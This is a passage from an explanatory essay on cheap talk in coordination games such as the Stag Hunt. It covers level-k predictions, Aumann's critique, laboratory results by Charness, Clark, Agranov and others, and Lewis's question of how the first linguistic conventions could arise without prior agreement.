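- A level-1 listener expects an honest message and does what the speaker does.
- A level-2 speaker expects the listener to believe her. She says "stag" and hunts stag, for a payoff of 9.
- A level-2 listener expects to hear "hare". If he hears "stag", he attributes it to an honest level-0 speaker and hunts stag too.

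Higher levels behave like level 2, so the pair hunts stag whenever the speaker is at level 2 or above and the listener is at level 1 or above.

If both can speak, a level-1 player plans to follow her partner's message. She can't predict what she will do, so she picks her own message at random. Two such players fail to coordinate half the time. A player at level 2 or above says "stag" and hunts stag regardless of her partner's message, so a level-1 partner hunts stag too. Suppose a share p of the population is at level 1, and the rest are at levels 2 and 3. The average payoff is then 9 − 2p with one-way talk, because a pair with a level-1 speaker earns 7 each instead of 9. With two-way talk it is 9 − 3p², because two level-1 players average 6.

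| Share at level 1 | No talk | One-way talk | Two-way talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 7 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| 90% | 7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |

Two-way talk is better if fewer than two-thirds of players are at level 1. Above about 82%, it is worse than silence.

The benefit extends to any finite two-player game in which one equilibrium gives both players more than every other outcome. Ellingsen and Östling prove that two players at level 2 or above always reach it, with one-way or two-way talk. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert's High Risk game shows how much difference this can make:

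| | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 5 | −50, −50 | 4, 4 |
| Y | −50, −50 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Z | 4, 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |

The outcome with 5 each is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Players who can talk need only level 2 to find it, but players who can't talk find it only from level 5 up. Without talk, two level-1 players choose W and Z and get 3 each. Two level-2 players choose V and X, two level-3 players choose U and Y, and in both cases each player loses 50.

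Talking beforehand helps large groups less. In the weak-link game, everybody picks a number and the lowest one determines how well the group does. The theory predicts the best outcome if all the players announce their choices and all are at level 2 or above. If even one player stays silent, the others can no longer be sure of the lowest number. Lewis describes a case where he thinks no amount of talk could help. A millionaire offers to divide his fortune equally among a thousand men if each sends him $10, and keeps the money if even one does not. If each man has a 99% chance of paying, independently of the others, then each faces a chance of about 1 in 23,000 that the other 999 all pay.

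### When talk makes things worse

Two-way communication can make coordination worse. Suppose the safe action is also the best one for both players. Two level-1 players who can't talk both choose it, but if both can talk, they send random messages, each follows the other's message, and they fail to coordinate half the time.

In other games, talk leads players to an equilibrium that is worse for them on average than what they would get without it. In Ellingsen and Östling's version of Chicken, two cautious players get 2.5 each, two bold players get 0 each, and when a bold player meets a cautious one, the bold player gets 3 and the cautious one gets 1. With one-way talk, one player is always bold and the other cautious, so they average 2. Without talk, players average more than 2 if fewer than a third of them are at level 2 and the rest are at levels 1 and 3, because both players are cautious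 in many pairs.

Talk also makes deception possible. In the following game, the row player does better with W whatever the column player does:

| | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| W | 3, 2 | 4, 0 |
| X | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without talk, row players from level 1 up play W and column players from level 1 up play Y. If the row player can speak, a level-2 speaker announces X but plays W. A level-1 or level-2 listener believes her, plays Z and gets 0, while she gets 4. Listeners from level 3 up ignore the message. In a common-payoff game, no speaker has a reason to mislead the listener, since doing so would lower her own payoff too.

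### Whether to believe "I will hunt stag"

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking beforehand is useless in the Stag Hunt because the players do not have a common payoff. Even a player who intends to hunt hare wants her partner to hunt stag, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would say "stag" whatever she planned to do, so her partner learns nothing from the message.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker would want to act on it once the listener believes it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would help anyway. Ellingsen and Östling use a model to explain why it might. A listener who isn't sure how the speaker thinks has some reason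 to take her message as honest. A speaker who expects to be believed gets 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting hare.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's claim in a Stag Hunt with students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing partners. One player sent the message "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B", where B was riskier but potentially more rewarding. Both players chose B in 86% of pairs, against 16% without messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of the messages promised cooperation, but the speakers kept that promise about one time in ten. The Stag Hunt results therefore can't come simply from a reluctance to break one's word.

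Farrell had suggested that Aumann's argument would be stronger if the speaker chose her action before her message. When Charness reversed the order, efficient play fell to 38%. Of the six groups, two played B almost throughout, two soon played A almost throughout, and two remained mixed. The payoffs were the same, so the order may have made listeners think harder about why the speaker would say "B". Timing also matters in *Believing When Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2020), which presents an equilibrium theory in which players believe a message whenever doing so makes sense.

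Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found much more support for Aumann. They let both players announce their intentions in two games that differ only in what the safe choice pays. In one game it always pays 800, so a player who makes it doesn't care what the partner does. In the other it pays 900 if the partner takes the risk and 700 otherwise, so Aumann's objection applies, because a player who plans to play safe still gains if the partner takes the risk. When both players announced the risky choice, both then made it in 93% of cases in the first game (137 of 148) but only 25% in the second (32 of 130).

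The table gives the share of pairs that reached the efficient outcome. It includes a recent experiment, described below, and one that Russell Cooper and colleagues published in 1992, in which the safe choice also paid the same whatever the partner did.

| Experiment | No talk | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 0% | 53% | 91% |
| Clark and colleagues, safe choice always pays 800 | 2% | – | 70% |
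| Clark and colleagues, safe choice pays 700 or 900 | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Charness | 16% | 86% | – |
| Agranov, equal payoffs | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| Agranov, unequal payoffs | 2% | 27% | 28% |

Talk raised efficient play in every row, so Aumann's conclusion is too strong as a prediction. It is less clear whether one player or both should talk. When Charness used the 700-or-900 payoffs with one-way written messages, 84% of pairs reached the efficient outcome, compared with 18.5% in Manchester, where both players sent messages by computer. The number of speakers may explain part of this gap, but so may the use of written slips instead of computers and differences between the two groups of students.

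The 18.5% is also lower than the level-k model predicts. Under two-way talk, the model has at least a quarter of pairs hunting stag, whatever the mix of levels. However, it describes first encounters, and these pairs had ten rounds in which they could stop trusting announcements. In another experiment, by Anthony Burton, Graham Loomes and Martin Sefton, by far the most common plan was to announce stag and then do whatever the partner had announced. Ellingsen and Östling note that the cognitive hierarchy model fits this result better than level-k, because its players always allow that an announcement may be honest.

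In *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov 2024), 136 people played online, either with equal payoffs or with payoffs that made only one of the two players better off in the efficient equilibrium. The total payoff was the same in both cases. With one-way communication, play was efficient 90% of the time when payoffs were equal and 27% when they were unequal, mainly because speakers proposed the efficient outcome less often. With equal payoffs, 92% of messages proposed it. With unequal payoffs, 48% did when the speaker stood to gain nothing and 38% when the speaker stood to gain. Disbelief mattered less, since at least 80% of pairs did what the message proposed. People apparently hesitate to propose an unequal bargain, even one that favours them.

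*How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?* (Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström, 2018) uses eight games that people played once, which avoids the effects of repetition. Speakers used messages both to coordinate and to deceive, and the more sophisticated speakers were particularly hard to explain with existing models.

Stronger forms of talk seem to work better. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2015), players who had voluntarily signed an oath to tell the truth coordinated nearly 50 percent more often, and listeners trusted their messages more. The oath resembles Lewis's promise, which itself gives people a reason to conform. In *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication* (2017), Crawford argues that a fixed list of messages is a handicap. A player who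 can write freely can acknowledge that hunting stag is risky for both players and explain why it is still worth it. He cites a 2016 experiment by Dugar and Shahriar in which messages in ordinary language did much better than fixed ones, and adds that no existing model explains the difference.

Even successful talk may produce less agreement than it seems. *Let's talk it over* (Crawford, 2017) gives a level-k analysis of players who each prefer a different equilibrium, in which the "agreements" they reach don't reflect a full meeting of minds. In a stag hunt, a level-1 listener and a level-2 speaker can both hunt stag while holding different and partly mistaken beliefs about each other. Such beliefs are enough to coordinate one hunt, but they are a weaker basis for a code that has to cover new cases.

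### The first agreement

All of these experiments rely on words that already have meanings. Ellingsen and Östling assume a common language and break ties in favour of honesty. Without that tie-breaker, talk has no effect in their model at any level of reasoning.

That brings back Lewis's original puzzle of how the words got their meanings. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1921 that we can hardly imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow. The philosopher W. V. Quine asked, "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?" An agreement about the first words would need earlier words, which would need an earlier agreement.

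Lewis answers that coordination requires each person to expect the others to do their part, and that an agreement is only one way to produce those expectations. If a phone call drops and you happen to ring back while I wait, and the call drops again, I will probably wait again and you will probably ring, although neither of us has proposed a rule. Lewis treats precedent as a kind of salience. The earlier solution stands out because it worked, each of us expects the other to notice this, and every repetition strengthens the expectation.

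Populations that copy success and learners who draw from urns can develop signals without forming any expectations about a partner. In *Communication and Coordination* (Miller and Moser, 2003), simple simulated agents could exchange initially meaningless tokens before playing a Stag Hunt. Without tokens, the population practically never settled on stag, but with four tokens and slightly more complex agents, it spent over 99% of the time there.

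People can also follow a convention without knowing that it is one. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members have never considered an alternative, so they can't have agreed to reject one. Their language is still a convention, because another would have served them equally well.

The regress therefore affects only the first code. People who already share a language can use it to agree on a better code for a particular purpose, as the sexton and Revere presumably used English to agree on what the lanterns would mean. A programmer who installs the same code in two machines avoids the problem because he or she doesn't need an agreement with anyone. Two programmers who work separately have to agree on the code, and they can do so only in a language they both already understand.
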